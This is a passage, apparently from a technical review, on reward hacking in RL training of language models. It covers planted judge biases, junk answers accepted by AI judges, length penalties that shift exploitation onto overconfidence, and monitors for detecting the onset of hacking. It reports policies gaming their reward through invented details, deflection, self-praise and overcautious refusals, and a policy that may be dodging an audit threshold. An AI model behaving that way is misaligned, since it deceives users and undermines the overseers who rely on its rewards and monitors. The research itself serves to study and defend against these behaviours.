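The clearest evidence against using length as a general alarm comes from runs in which the team changed the reward. All of these runs used the Qwen policy with the Qwen proxy. An audit replaced a randomly chosen response's proxy reward with its gold reward, minus a penalty if the response's rent was unusually high. Two AI judges not used in training compared each final policy's responses with the starting policy's.

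| Training reward | Mean length, in tokens | Capture index | Win rate over starting policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | 424 | 0.41 | 67% |
| Proxy minus a length penalty | 152 | 0.60 | 60% |
| Lower score of two proxies | 728 | 0.22 | 61% |
| Proxy, with 20% of responses audited | 504 | 0.11 | 71% |
| Gold reward | 525 | −0.26 | 76% |

The policy trained on gold reward wrote longer responses than the one trained on the proxy, and the judges liked its responses best. Its capture index was negative, which means that gold reward gained more than proxy reward. The length penalty produced the flattest length trajectory and the highest capture index. The shortest and the longest responses had the two lowest win rates with the judges, so neither a rise nor a fall in length reliably indicated quality.

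An alarm set at an average length of 450 tokens would have gone off in the gold and audited runs by the end of training, but not in the ordinary run.

A policy may also learn to evade a detector that is part of its reward. In one condition, the team audited responses that the Qwen proxy scored much higher than the Llama proxy did, with the threshold set to catch 5% of the starting policy's responses. The proxies disagreed more as training went on, and the rule ended up catching 8.2%. There were also 3.7% more responses just below the threshold than expected from a smooth distribution. This may mean that the policy had begun to avoid crossing the threshold, although the difference from a control run with random audits was not quite statistically significant. Random audits raised the win rate by about as much per audit as these targeted ones. Frequent random audits with small fines worked better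 than rare ones with large fines when the expected fine was the same.

### Invented details and deflected questions

Some of the remaining rent came from behaviour that counting headings or words would not detect. Wang and colleagues looked for it by putting two sets of questions to the starting policies and the 12 final ones. One set contained 300 factual questions, asked plainly and again with hints about the answer. The other was the set of questions about things that do not exist, where the honest response is that the item cannot be verified.

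| Policy | Plain questions answered correctly | Plain questions left unanswered | Invented details about nonexistent items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before RL | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen, after RL with Qwen proxy | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen, after RL with Llama proxy | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama, before RL | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Llama, after RL with Qwen proxy | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Llama, after RL with Llama proxy | 2% | 98% | 30% |

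Both policies answered nearly everything when trained against the Qwen proxy, making up details when there was nothing to know. When trained against the Llama proxy, both stopped answering and typically explained how to look the answer up. That fits with the resource lists and long responses in the same runs.

The proxies' scores for the starting policies' responses explain part of this. The Qwen proxy scored invented details 0.46 and 0.73 standard deviations higher than honest uncertainty on the two policies' responses, while the gold models scored them 0.80 to 1.12 lower. On the Qwen policy's responses, the Llama proxy did not score invented details higher than honest uncertainty. After RL against the Llama proxy, invented details scored about half a standard deviation lower than honest uncertainty.

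The Llama policy's behaviour is harder to explain. The Llama proxy initially scored that policy's inventions 0.56 higher than its admissions of uncertainty, but the policy invented much less after training. The proxy apparently scored deflection higher than either. A developer who tests a reward model by comparing only two kinds of response could therefore miss the behaviour that the policy will adopt.

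The two equally accurate proxies could have come to have such different preferences through their pretraining, the amount of preference data they learned from, or both. The experiment can't separate these causes, because matching the proxies' accuracy meant training Qwen on 3,000 pairs and Llama on 20,000. Whether the policy and proxy came from the same model family mattered less. Proxies scored their own family's responses about 0.1 standard deviations too high, but the policy did not gain any more unmatched reward from a related proxy. The amount of preference data had a larger effect on how exploitable a proxy was. In best-of-n selection among 64 responses, the average capture index fell from 0.42 with 5,000 pairs to 0.17 with 80,000.

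Monitoring is difficult because the feature that reveals overoptimization depends on the proxy. A detector for deflection would have shown a huge change in the Llama-proxy runs and nothing in the Qwen policy's run with the Qwen proxy. In runs where deflection does increase, the detector could be very sensitive. With 300 questions and a starting rate of 10%, the smallest detectable rise by Kaplan's definition is about 7 points, an eighth of the Qwen policy's eventual rise with the Llama proxy. The team saved only the final checkpoints, so it is unknown whether deflection rose that much before gold reward levelled off.

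### Sycophancy stayed flat

Wang and colleagues used hints in factual questions to test for sycophancy. In one form, the user suggested a wrong answer but admitted to being unsure. They counted only responses that committed to either the right answer or the suggested wrong one, and measured how much the suggestion raised the share of wrong answers.

Both starting policies were very suggestible. The share of wrong answers rose by 57 percentage points for Qwen and 64 for Llama. After RL, the figures for the four pairings were between 49 and 67 points, and none differed from its starting policy's by more than 9. (The figure for the Llama policy and Llama proxy is very uncertain, since that policy rarely committed to an answer.)

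Within each model, sycophantic responses, those that adopted the wrong suggestion, had gold rewards 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower than the others. The two groups' proxy rewards were similar, with differences from −0.21 to 0.18. This agrees with the covariance law, by which a behaviour with almost no advantage under the proxy should spread little, however harmful it is. Wang and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy would grow under a reward model that favoured agreement.

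Sycophancy contributed to the level of rent in every model, including the starting ones, but it can't account for much of the rise. A flat sycophancy trajectory therefore doesn't show whether the policy is exploiting its reward model in other ways.

### Public checkpoints

The same team ran its detectors on larger models with published intermediate checkpoints: Tulu 3 (8 billion parameters), OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 (7 billion each). For each model, the team compared the checkpoints taken after supervised fine-tuning, after direct preference optimization (DPO), and after a final stage of RL with checkable rewards. DPO trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

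Across 1,000 prompts, the share of responses with formatting rose during the preference stage by 24 percentage points in Tulu 3, 23 in OLMo 2 and 15 in OLMo 3. It then stayed flat in the final stage, which had no learned model scoring style. The timing suggests that preference learning increased the formatting.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes similar pressure in another developer's training. It forecasts how a behaviour will change during RL by multiplying the behaviour's frequency before RL by its average advantage under the reward. For a feature that is either present or absent, this product equals the covariance in the law. The developer used these forecasts to design filters and reward changes that would suppress unnecessary Markdown and templated responses.

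These results don't establish whether the extra formatting in the public models was exploitation. DPO has no proxy score to compare with gold reward, so nobody can calculate rent for these checkpoints, even though Wang and colleagues scored the responses with their gold models. One checkpoint per stage is also too few to show whether quality peaked partway through. In the follow-up on the small Qwen policies, formatting rose under better reward models while gold reward rose and rent fell, and the heading counts in the public models could also fit that pattern.

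## Feature drift in runs with a planted judge bias

The small policies and the public models could not show whether a feature changed before quality fell, partly because nobody knew in advance which features received too much reward. Researchers can avoid that problem by planting the flaw themselves, so they know what to count from the first step. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* does this in an environment called CHERRL, where an AI judge gives a bonus for one chosen feature.

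### A bonus for one feature

Each CHERRL run uses two AI judges, both running the model Qwen3.5-27B. The first grades a response against a rubric and gives it a clean score between 0 and 1. The second looks only for the chosen feature. The proxy reward is

proxy reward = clean score + 0.5 · b

where b is 1 if the second judge finds the feature and 0 if it doesn't. A mediocre response with a clean score of 0.5 can therefore earn as much as a perfect one, just by including the feature.

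The policy was Qwen3-4B, with 4 billion parameters, trained with GRPO. It trained either on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks, or on the medical questions in HealthBench. The researchers planted one of four biases in each run:

- Lexical bias rewarded particular words. On VerInstruct these were "empower" and its relatives, and on HealthBench they were closings such as "feel free to ask".
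- Tone bias rewarded blessing phrases, which on HealthBench meant polite or reassuring closings.
- Self-praise bias rewarded remarks about how well the response met the user's needs.
- Format bias rewarded a fixed structure, which on VerInstruct had three parts.

The policy exploited the judge's planted bias in six of the eight settings, but not with tone bias on VerInstruct or format bias on HealthBench. The researchers suggest that the policy produced these features so rarely in those two settings that training had little to reinforce.

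### Dating the onset

The onset rule combines two measurements taken at every training step:

1. Compute the reward gap, which is the average proxy reward minus the average clean score.
2. Take the outputs with a proxy reward of at least 0.99 and compute the share that have the feature, using pattern rules written for that run. Skip the step if there are fewer than 20 such outputs.
3. Smooth both series by averaging over five steps, from two before the current one to two after it.
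4. Choose a threshold for the gap (0.08, 0.10 or 0.12) and one for the share (15, 20, 25 or 30%), and find the first step at which both series meet their thresholds.
5. Repeat for all 12 pairs of thresholds. The onset is the most frequent of the 12 steps, or the earlier one if there is a tie.

| Dataset | Planted bias | Onset | Earliest and latest of the 12 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Lexical | 116 | 115, 161 |
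| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 301, 443 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478, 492 |
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 68, 79 |
| HealthBench | Lexical | 91 | 91, 95 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460, 466 |

The choice of thresholds moves the onset by at most 14 steps in four of the runs, but by up to 142 steps in the format run because the format spread so gradually.

Five authors also labelled 120 responses for how visible the feature was, without knowing which step each response came from. Any two of them gave the same label 85% of the time. People can evidently recognize these features consistently, though this agreement doesn't confirm the dates.

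### The gap and the feature are the same curve

The proxy reward minus the clean score is just the bonus, so the reward gap is 0.5 times the share of responses in which the second judge found the feature. Gap thresholds of 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12 therefore correspond to 16%, 20% and 24% of responses. Because the clean score cancels out, a run would have the same onset even if its clean score had risen throughout.

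The main limit on CHERRL as evidence about early warning is that the gap is a multiple of the feature's frequency, so neither can lead the other. An alarm set to go off when the feature appears in 10% of responses would precede all of these onsets, but only because the feature's frequency has to pass 10% before it reaches 16%. The alarm's lead time would measure how fast the feature spreads.

The share of high-scoring outputs that have the feature can rise before the gap does. A response with the feature needs a clean score of only 0.49 to reach the 0.99 cutoff, while a response without it needs 0.99. Suppose that 10% of responses have the feature, and that half of all responses have a clean score of at least 0.49 and a tenth have at least 0.99, whether or not they have the feature. Then 36% of the high-scoring outputs have it. In the format run, this share, smoothed separately, passed 20%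 at step 171 and 25% at step 224, well before the onset at step 301. A developer who looks at the highest-scoring responses will notice a rewarded feature sooner than one who looks at a random sample, and needs only the proxy reward to find those responses.

A larger bonus can also bring the onset forward without changing the responses, because the same share of responses with the format produces a larger gap. The researchers repeated the format run with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. The format spread at almost the same rate in all three runs, passing 20% at steps 171, 171 and 169 in order of increasing bonus, but the onset came earlier as the bonus increased, at steps 316, 301 and 262.

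### The clean score as an independent clock

Only the clean score can show whether the feature moved before quality did. In the runs with exploitation, the clean score levelled off or fell after the onset while proxy reward kept climbing. But the researchers recorded when the gap appeared, not when the clean score stopped rising, so we can't use their figures to calculate any lead time between the feature's movement and the loss of quality.

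The covariance law suggests what that lead time might look like. Let p be the share of responses to a prompt that have the feature, and let D be the average clean score of those responses minus the average of the others. Ignoring GRPO's rescaling, the clean score changes in proportion to

Cov(clean, proxy) = Var(clean) + 0.5 · p(1 − p)D

If the feature tends to accompany worse responses, D is negative and the second term pulls the clean score down. This effect is largest when half of the responses have the feature. With D at −0.15, the second term is −0.019 at p = 50% and only −0.004 at p = 5%. At p = 50%, the clean score therefore falls if its standard deviation among responses to one prompt is below about 0.14.

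By this reasoning, most of the harm comes while the feature's share is rising through the middle of its range, so an alarm set at a low share should come before most of the harm. It may leave little time to react, though. In the HealthBench lexical run, the feature's share passed 20% at step 93, 40% at step 103 and 60% at step 111. An alarm at 20% would have come only about 14 steps before the share reached 50%.

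The clean score is also not strictly a gold reward, because it is part of the proxy reward and training optimizes it directly. The policy may have exploited the first judge's own biases as well as the planted one. As a check, two authors graded responses from 24 sampled steps, and their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average. Yang and colleagues had a more independent measure, a stronger judge that they kept for evaluation. It came from a different model family and graded responses to prompts from outside the training distribution.

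For CHERRL, the nearest equivalent is a set of benchmark scores for the final policies. IFBench tests instruction following.

| Training reward | IFBench, after training on VerInstruct | HealthBench, after training on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Clean score only | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Lexical bonus | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Tone bonus | – | 43.2 |
| Format bonus | 27.3 | – |
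| Self-praise bonus | 23.7 | 36.1 |

Every planted bias left the policy worse than training on the clean score alone. Self-praise caused the largest loss on both datasets despite having the latest onset, so an early onset did not mean a worse outcome. On HealthBench, the policies with lexical and tone bonuses began exploiting them before step 100 and still finished slightly above the starting policy. An alarm on "feel free" would have identified a policy that was worse than it could have been, but no worse than at the start.

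### Odds ratios and starting frequency

The onsets range from step 68 to step 478. The CHERRL researchers explain this by how closely each feature went along with good answers early in training. They counted a response as successful if its clean score was above 0.5, and computed an odds ratio from the first 60 steps:

odds ratio = (odds that a successful response has the feature) / (odds that an unsuccessful one has it)

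If 6% of successful responses and 4% of unsuccessful ones had the feature, the odds ratio would be about 1.5. A value below 1 means the feature is more common in unsuccessful responses.

On VerInstruct, the odds ratios were 1.09 for lexical bias, 0.86 for format and 0.53 for self-praise. On HealthBench, they were 1.02 for tone, 0.91 for lexical bias and 0.57 for self-praise. Within each dataset, the higher the ratio, the earlier the onset. The proposed reason is that training reinforces a feature along with the good answers that contain it, which raises the feature to a level where the bonus can drive further increases.

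The link between a higher ratio and an earlier onset rests on six runs. Chance alone would put both sets of three in the predicted order one time in 36, and the two sets are not fully independent because lexical bias and self-praise appear in both. The paper describes the relationship as holding at every bonus size, but at a bonus of 0.3, VerInstruct format had a higher ratio than HealthBench lexical bias (0.88 against 0.79) and a much later onset (316 against 133). The same reversal occurred at a bonus of 1.0. The ratios are also unstable. At the standard bonus of 0.5, the format's ratio was 1.01 over the first 30 steps and 0.86 over the first 60.

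The differences in odds ratio also look too small to explain the delays. Suppose half of the responses without self-praise succeed. An odds ratio of 0.53 then means that 35% of those with self-praise succeed. If this lowers their average clean score by 0.1, the net advantage of self-praise falls from 0.5 to 0.4. Its log-odds should then rise about a fifth more slowly, but its onset on VerInstruct came four times as late as lexical bias's. A lower starting frequency could easily cause a delay of that size, since a rare feature takes much longer to become visible under the same pressure.

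Experiments in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) also support this explanation. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on maths problems, with an AI judge comparing each answer with a reference. Such judges sometimes accept junk, such as a single opening brace or the words "Thought process:". The researchers fine-tuned the policy to write 14 kinds of junk answer at different rates. Before training it with the judge, they calculated the "exposure" of each kind by multiplying how often the policy wrote it by how often the judge accepted it.

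Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first pattern the policy exploited was the one with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone would have predicted the right pattern in 6 runs, and the policy's starting frequency alone in 2. The time to onset was also roughly inversely proportional to exposure. In CHERRL, the second judge gives a reward whenever it detects the feature, so differences in exposure would come mostly from starting frequency.

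Lyu and colleagues also ran a policy that had not learned the junk answers. It wrote only 5 of them in 76,800 responses, and much like in the two CHERRL settings without exploitation, exploitation never began. When they built a judge that accepted any answer outside the usual answer box, exploitation began at step 150, after about 300 accepted examples. These were less than 1% of the roughly 38,400 responses the policy had written by then. A developer who had thought to count such a pattern in every training response could have found it well before it showed up in a small evaluation sample.

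A feature can decline while exploitation continues. In three of four runs from a smaller follow-up, a second junk answer, which the judge accepted more often, had replaced the first by step 300. A developer counting only the first answer would have seen it fade and might have concluded that the exploitation had ended.

Onset also varies between runs with the same settings. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 runs on coding tasks and defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the responses exploited a loophole. It included 10 seeds for each of eight training recipes, and tested how well five of the runs predicted the other five. The median onset was off by 24% on average. A single run would presumably be a worse guide. In CHERRL, the difference between onsets at steps 68 and 91 might therefore disappear or reverse in a rerun, while the difference between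 68 and 460 probably would not.

Deng and colleagues also found that a policy that exploited the loophole more often at the start did not necessarily reach onset sooner. Prompt order, learning rate and the number of responses per prompt all affected when onset occurred. Starting frequency is therefore more useful for comparing features within one training recipe than for predicting the time of onset across recipes.

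### Why the format spread slowly

In five of the six CHERRL runs, the frequency of the planted feature rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps after exploitation began. The exception was the run with the format feature on VerInstruct, where the frequency took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%.

The researchers suspected that the policy found the format hard to write. To test this, they asked Qwen3-4B directly for each feature 300 times and had that feature's judge check each result. The policy succeeded 100% of the time with the lexical feature, 99% with tone and 95% with self-praise, but only 66% with the format. A failed attempt at the format gets no bonus, so training has fewer successes to reinforce.

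Difficulty may be only part of the explanation. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 brought the HealthBench lexical feature to 20% at step 80 instead of step 139, but made almost no difference to the format. If the bonus were driving the format's growth, tripling it should have sped that growth up. The format may therefore have been spreading partly for another reason. Counting it in a run with no planted bias would test this.

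Features that the policy could easily produce on request did not necessarily appear early. The policy produced self-praise 95% of the time when asked, but self-praise had the latest onset on both datasets. Testing whether the policy can produce a feature on request may help predict how fast the feature will spread once the policy has found it, but not when the policy will find it.

### Locating the onset from the training log

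Because the onsets in CHERRL are known, its runs can also be used to test detectors that aren't given a feature to look for. The CHERRL team built one such detector, an agent (a language model with tools) that reads a log of the run. For each response, the log contains the training step, the prompt, the output, the proxy reward and the rubric, but not the clean score or the bonus.

The agent first samples early, middle and late checkpoints, looks for something that has changed, and writes a short program to count it. It then narrows the range of steps in which the count rises and reads that range more closely. In one HealthBench run, the agent noticed the "feel free" closings, measured how common they were at several steps, and correctly identified step 91 as the onset.

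The table compares the agent's average estimates with those of a simpler monitor, which looked at three responses from each of 16 evenly spaced steps. The monitor could also read the policy's reasoning, but it judged each step separately.

| Run | Onset | Agent | Step-by-step monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct lexical | 116 | 132 | 169 |
| VerInstruct format | 301 | 383 | 283 |
| VerInstruct self-praise | 478 | 482 | 332 |
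| HealthBench tone | 68 | 75 | No alert |
| HealthBench lexical | 91 | 86 | No alert |
| HealthBench self-praise | 460 | 454 | No alert |

The agent's errors total 120 steps, 82 of them from the format run, where the onset is uncertain. General-purpose coding agents given the same logs had total errors of 198 to 420 steps. The monitor missed three of the six runs, as did a version with access to the proxy reward. This makes sense because a single medical answer that ends with "feel free to ask" just looks polite, and the phrase becomes suspicious only when its frequency has jumped.

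The monitor's date for self-praise, 146 steps before the onset, is weak evidence of an advance warning because its estimates had a typical standard deviation of about 160 steps across four of the runs when the team repeated the test. The agent's estimates varied by about 8 steps.

The agent was better at identifying when a change happened than at explaining it. On HealthBench, it attributed the tone bias to padding with commentary about the answer, and it once labelled the lexical bias as growing length, even though it cited the phrase "feel free" as evidence.

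The agent does not give early warning in these tests, because it reads the complete log and works backwards from late checkpoints, where the feature is most obvious. Its input also depends on the whole run, since the researchers divide every proxy reward by the largest one in the log. When they limited the agent's tool calls, it often placed the onset near the end of training. A developer could run the agent repeatedly during training on the log so far, for about 5 cents each time, but the researchers did not test this. All six logs came from runs with exploitation, so they don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm in a healthy run.

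### Length and disclaimers without a planted bias

Mahmoud and colleagues studied the same kind of training without planting anything. Their four main runs paired a weak or a strong training judge with medical or science questions, and their panel of three models supplied the reference score. All four runs produced longer responses:

| Questions | Training judge | Growth in length | Panel's score |
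|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Weak | 4.1 times | Peaked mid-training |
| Medical | Strong | 2.8 times | Rose until near the end |
| Science | Weak | 2.4 times | Peaked mid-training |
| Science | Strong | 1.6 times | Rose until near the end |

For the same type of question, responses grew more under the weak judge. But no single length threshold separates weak-judge runs from strong-judge runs, because one low enough to flag the weak science run would also flag the strong medical run. In the weak medical run, the panel's score reached 0.379 at step 250, was the same at step 350 and had dropped to 0.360 by step 450. Even with a complete record of response length, there would have been only a flat peak to predict.

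The strong medical run has length and an outside score at the same checkpoints, for responses to the HealthBench questions.

| Step | Mean length, in characters | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,067 | 0.212 |
| 75 | 2,692 | 0.252 |
| 225 | 3,126 | 0.293 |
| 375 | 3,400 | 0.314 |
| 425 | 3,470 | 0.313 |

An alarm set at a 30% increase in length would have gone off at step 75, 300 steps before the highest score. The warning would not have been useful on this benchmark, because about 60% of the improvement came after step 75 and the score had hardly declined by the end. Judges who did not use the rubric rated this policy lower, so whether the alarm was false depends on whether one trusts the benchmark score or those judges.

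Safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor, were another countable feature that changed. The strong medical policy went from satisfying 26% of the rubric criteria that asked for them to satisfying 60%, the largest increase for any type of criterion. On criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content, it went from 52 to 50%. Among responses to the same prompt at different checkpoints, longer ones tended to satisfy more of the criteria that asked for something to be present (a correlation of 0.53), but length had no correlation with satisfying the criteria about avoiding things.

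The weak judge's errors were harder to see in the text. At each checkpoint, the team measured what share of the judge's newly credited criteria the whole panel rejected. In the weak medical run, this share rose from 39% to 65%. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise, so the effect was not limited to the smallest policy.

Across all four runs, 36% of these wrongly credited criteria had several parts, and the response met only some of them. In another 35%, the judge accepted something the response only implied, and in the remaining 29% it accepted a related idea or the right general topic. These proportions barely changed during training. A program can count the phrases or structures that a CHERRL policy uses to exploit its judge, but a response that names two of three required symptoms looks much like one that names all three.

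## When feature drift gives a false alarm or none

The medical runs show that a feature alarm can fire too early or miss errors. Length rose hundreds of steps before the HealthBench score stopped improving, and many of the judge's errors had no textual feature that a program could count. An alarm can also fail if exploitation moves to an untracked feature or if the alarm's threshold came from a different kind of run. Each failure has remedies, but most need gold reward or other information from outside the text.

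### Harmless drift

Answers may grow longer or more structured because that makes them better. A control run can test this by training the same starting policy on gold reward with all other settings unchanged. If a feature also rises in the control run, its rise alone is not evidence of exploitation. Responses grew longer in the control runs by Wang and colleagues and by Kim and Seo, so an alarm on growing length would have stopped both runs.

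Unhealthy runs wrote more than the control in one study and less in the other. Kim and Seo's policy trained on length alone wrote far more than their control, so a threshold just above the control's length would have flagged it. In the rent study, a threshold set the same way would have missed the ordinary runs, which wrote about 100 tokens less than the control. That control had also improved more by the end, so a fairer comparison would use the checkpoint where its gold reward matched that of the ordinary runs.

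A 600-step run in the rent study took four A100 processors 7.4 to 8.8 hours, or about 30 to 35 processor-hours. A control run takes about the same amount of compute and needs a gold score for each of its 307,000 responses, which is too many for human raters. A developer who can get gold scores for every response could also train on them, so a control run makes most sense as a small experiment, done once to learn how features change when training goes well.

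A gold model used for training also becomes a proxy with its own flaws. Half of the gold reward in the rent study came from an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. Lamparth and colleagues cite an audit that tested this model on responses rewritten without changing their length. Of 17 candidate features, the model rewarded 10 that a strong AI judge marked down, including made-up supporting details. A control run might increase such features and make them look harmless.

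A less resource-intensive check is whether gold reward falls as the feature rises among responses to the same prompt. Wang and colleagues estimated the slope of gold reward against log length. The last column of the table multiplies this slope by the growth in log length to give the change in gold reward that would go with the extra length.

| Policy and proxy | Growth in length | Proxy slope | Gold slope | Implied change in gold reward |
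|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Qwen | 1.9 times | 0.17 | 0.06 | +0.04 |
| Qwen, Llama | 3.9 times | 0.15 | 0.05 | +0.07 |
| Llama, Qwen | 1.4 times | 0.11 | −0.05 | −0.02 |
| Llama, Llama | 2.5 times | 0.14 | −0.07 | −0.07 |

By this check, a length alarm would be false for the Qwen policies and justified for the Llama policies. But the slopes are only correlations, and the changes they imply are tiny compared with the gold gain of more than 1 standard deviation in the runs with the Qwen policy and Qwen proxy.

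The timing of the check matters. The proxy and gold slopes were almost identical among the starting policies' responses, so a developer who ran the check before training would have concluded that the proxy valued length correctly.

Suppose that, among responses to one prompt, gold reward has a standard deviation of 0.5 and log length has a standard deviation of 0.3 (both figures are invented). With eight responses per prompt, a test at the 5% level then needs about 10,000 gold scores to detect a slope of 0.05 in gold reward against log length four times out of five. A developer could wait for an alarm and then score 10,000 fresh responses from that checkpoint, about a thirtieth of the gold scores that a control run needs. Routine monitoring can supply the scores instead. The rent study scored 10% of training responses with the gold models without using the scores for training. Scoring all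 eight responses to one prompt in ten is better for this test than scoring a random tenth of responses, which would leave most prompts with at most one scored response and nothing to compare it with.

### Missed harm

Counts of words and headings can stay flat while the content gets worse. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* sorts exploits into four levels:

- Feature-level exploits add traits that tend to go with high scores, such as verbosity or formatting.
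- Representation-level exploits skip the real work, for example by making up the reasoning behind an answer.
- Evaluator-level exploits target the blind spots of a particular judge.
- Environment-level exploits tamper with the tests, logs or tools that produce the score.

The survey attributes the second level to compression. A reward reduces many qualities to one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument can get the same score. If they also have the same length and number of headings, counting those features can't distinguish them either, for the same reason.

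Content failures can have high rent. When Wang and colleagues asked their starting policies about things that do not exist, responses with invented details had over 1.5 standard deviations more rent under the Qwen proxy than responses that admitted uncertainty. Formatting accounted for only about 0.3 standard deviations of rent at the end of the runs with the Qwen policy and Qwen proxy, though the comparison is rough because the prompts differed.

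The usual reply is to add content probes, which are questions with a known right way to respond. These are no longer surface measures, because scoring them requires information that isn't in the response. In the rent study, the judge of invented details was told in advance that the item did not exist, and the judge of factual answers was given the correct answer.

Probes are cheap to run once someone has written them. One of the study's AI judges made 2,100 comparisons for $0.29. At that price, labelling 600 probe answers at each of 60 checkpoints would cost about $5, plus the computing time to generate the answers.

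A probe can still miss a change if the failure is already common. The starting Llama policy invented details in 95% of its responses to the nonexistent items, so the rate could rise by at most 5 points, which is about the smallest change 300 questions can detect. Probes also cover only the failures that someone thought of, and may track one that training does not affect, as with the sycophancy that did not grow.

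Open-ended discovery, in which an AI judge describes how pairs of responses differ, can suggest failures that nobody listed, but its results depend heavily on the prompts. In the rent study, it found that high-rent responses more often had lists of external resources and notes about the model's knowledge cutoff, which fits the policies' later tendency to deflect questions. But none of the six categories with a clear direction concerned whether details were true, probably because ordinary requests seldom lead a model to make details up. The method also needs gold scores. It would be most useful when a developer knows that something is wrong but not what to count, as with the late rise in rent outside the tracked features.

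### Displaced drift

A developer who sees responses getting longer may add a length penalty. The length trajectory then flattens, but the policy may exploit the reward model in another way. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, and demonstrated it with a Llama 3.2 model of 3 billion parameters that could already follow instructions. They trained it with GRPO for 600 steps, sampling four responses per prompt, on the reward

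R − λ · (number of tokens) / 100

where R is the score from a frozen reward model with 8 billion parameters. They used three penalty levels, λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four seeds each. At λ = 8, a response that is 25 tokens shorter earns 2 extra points.

After training, they tested each policy on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, and 1,000 open-ended trivia questions from TriviaQA. For each trivia answer, the policy also stated the probability that the answer was correct. They then challenged the policy's answers to another set of questions and counted how often it switched from a correct answer to a wrong one.

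| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length, in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Mean stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Correct answers given up | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

The strongest penalty made responses 17% shorter than no penalty did. Trivia accuracy fell by 15 points, while stated confidence rose by 4. Confidence also became a worse guide to correctness, as the chance that a random right answer had higher stated confidence than a random wrong one fell from 72% to 65%. MMLU accuracy and the tendency to abandon correct answers did not change significantly. The penalty caused these changes, since accuracy and confidence stayed at their starting levels without it.

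How it did so is less certain. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages hedging, which takes up tokens, and that reward models tend to give confident wording higher scores. They did not test whether this reward model scores confident answers higher at equal length, and they did not measure refusals. The result also comes from a single policy, reward model and set of training prompts.

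Confidence would have given only a weak warning, since it rose by 4 points, much less than accuracy fell, and at λ = 4 neither change was clearly significant. Measuring it also required a probe, because the policy stated its confidence only when asked. The researchers tested only final checkpoints, so they could not tell whether confidence rose before accuracy fell.

A length penalty does not always shift exploitation to confidence. In a 2025 experiment cited by Lamparth and colleagues, Miao and colleagues trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with a similar penalty. An AI judge's preference for the policies still declined late in training, and Miao and colleagues attributed the remaining exploitation to overcautious refusals.

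### Telling success from substitution

Lamparth and colleagues classify the effect of a correction like this by comparing a policy trained on the original reward with one trained on the corrected reward. They look at the change in true reward and at whether the average of any other spurious feature (one that does not itself make a response better) has shifted.

| True reward | No other spurious feature shifts | Another spurious feature shifts |
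|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

If trivia accuracy stands in for true reward, the runs at λ = 8 show harmful substitution. They would show overcorrection if the penalty had removed useful content without increasing another bias.

Developers often test a corrected reward model on an audit set, a fixed collection of responses. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on such a set can reliably tell these outcomes apart, even if the set includes every response's true reward. The proof uses an artificial case with three features, which we can think of as length, confidence and quality. These features are independent in the audit set. The true reward is quality alone, the proxy is the sum of all three, and the correction removes length from the proxy.

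With a KL penalty of strength β, the correction changes the average of each feature by

−Cov(feature, length) / β

where the covariance is taken over the starting policy's responses. This is the covariance law again, with the removal of length as the change in reward. The table applies it to four starting policies with β = 1. It follows the paper's construction, with signs chosen so that confidence rises when length falls.

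| Cov(length, confidence) | Cov(length, quality) | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | 0.2 | +0.5 | −0.2 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

All four rows use the same proxy, correction and audit set, so their audit scores are identical. The outcomes differ because length correlates with different things in each policy's writing.

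Measurements on the trained policies' own responses do separate the outcomes, because the outcome table consists of those measurements. Both feature averages, which determine a run's column, and true reward, which determines its row, are needed. A dashboard of surface features alone could therefore show that confidence had risen, but not whether the policy had got better or worse.

The classification also holds only for the listed features, since the policy could have moved to exploiting one that nobody measured. Every average shifts a little by chance, so if ten unrelated features are each tested at the usual 5% level, at least one will seem to shift about 40% of the time even when none has really changed.

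A published length correction shows how an audit score can mislead. It fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts the curve from the reward. Lamparth and colleagues applied it to five reward models, using 64 responses per prompt from a small Llama policy. On general requests, the average absolute correlation between reward and length across all responses fell from 0.32 to 0.04. Among responses to the same prompt, the only ones best-of-n selection compares, it rose from 0.10 to 0.12. The selected responses got better for two reward models, worse for two and about the same for one. On maths problems, one reward model's selections dropped from 71.5% to 67.9% correct.

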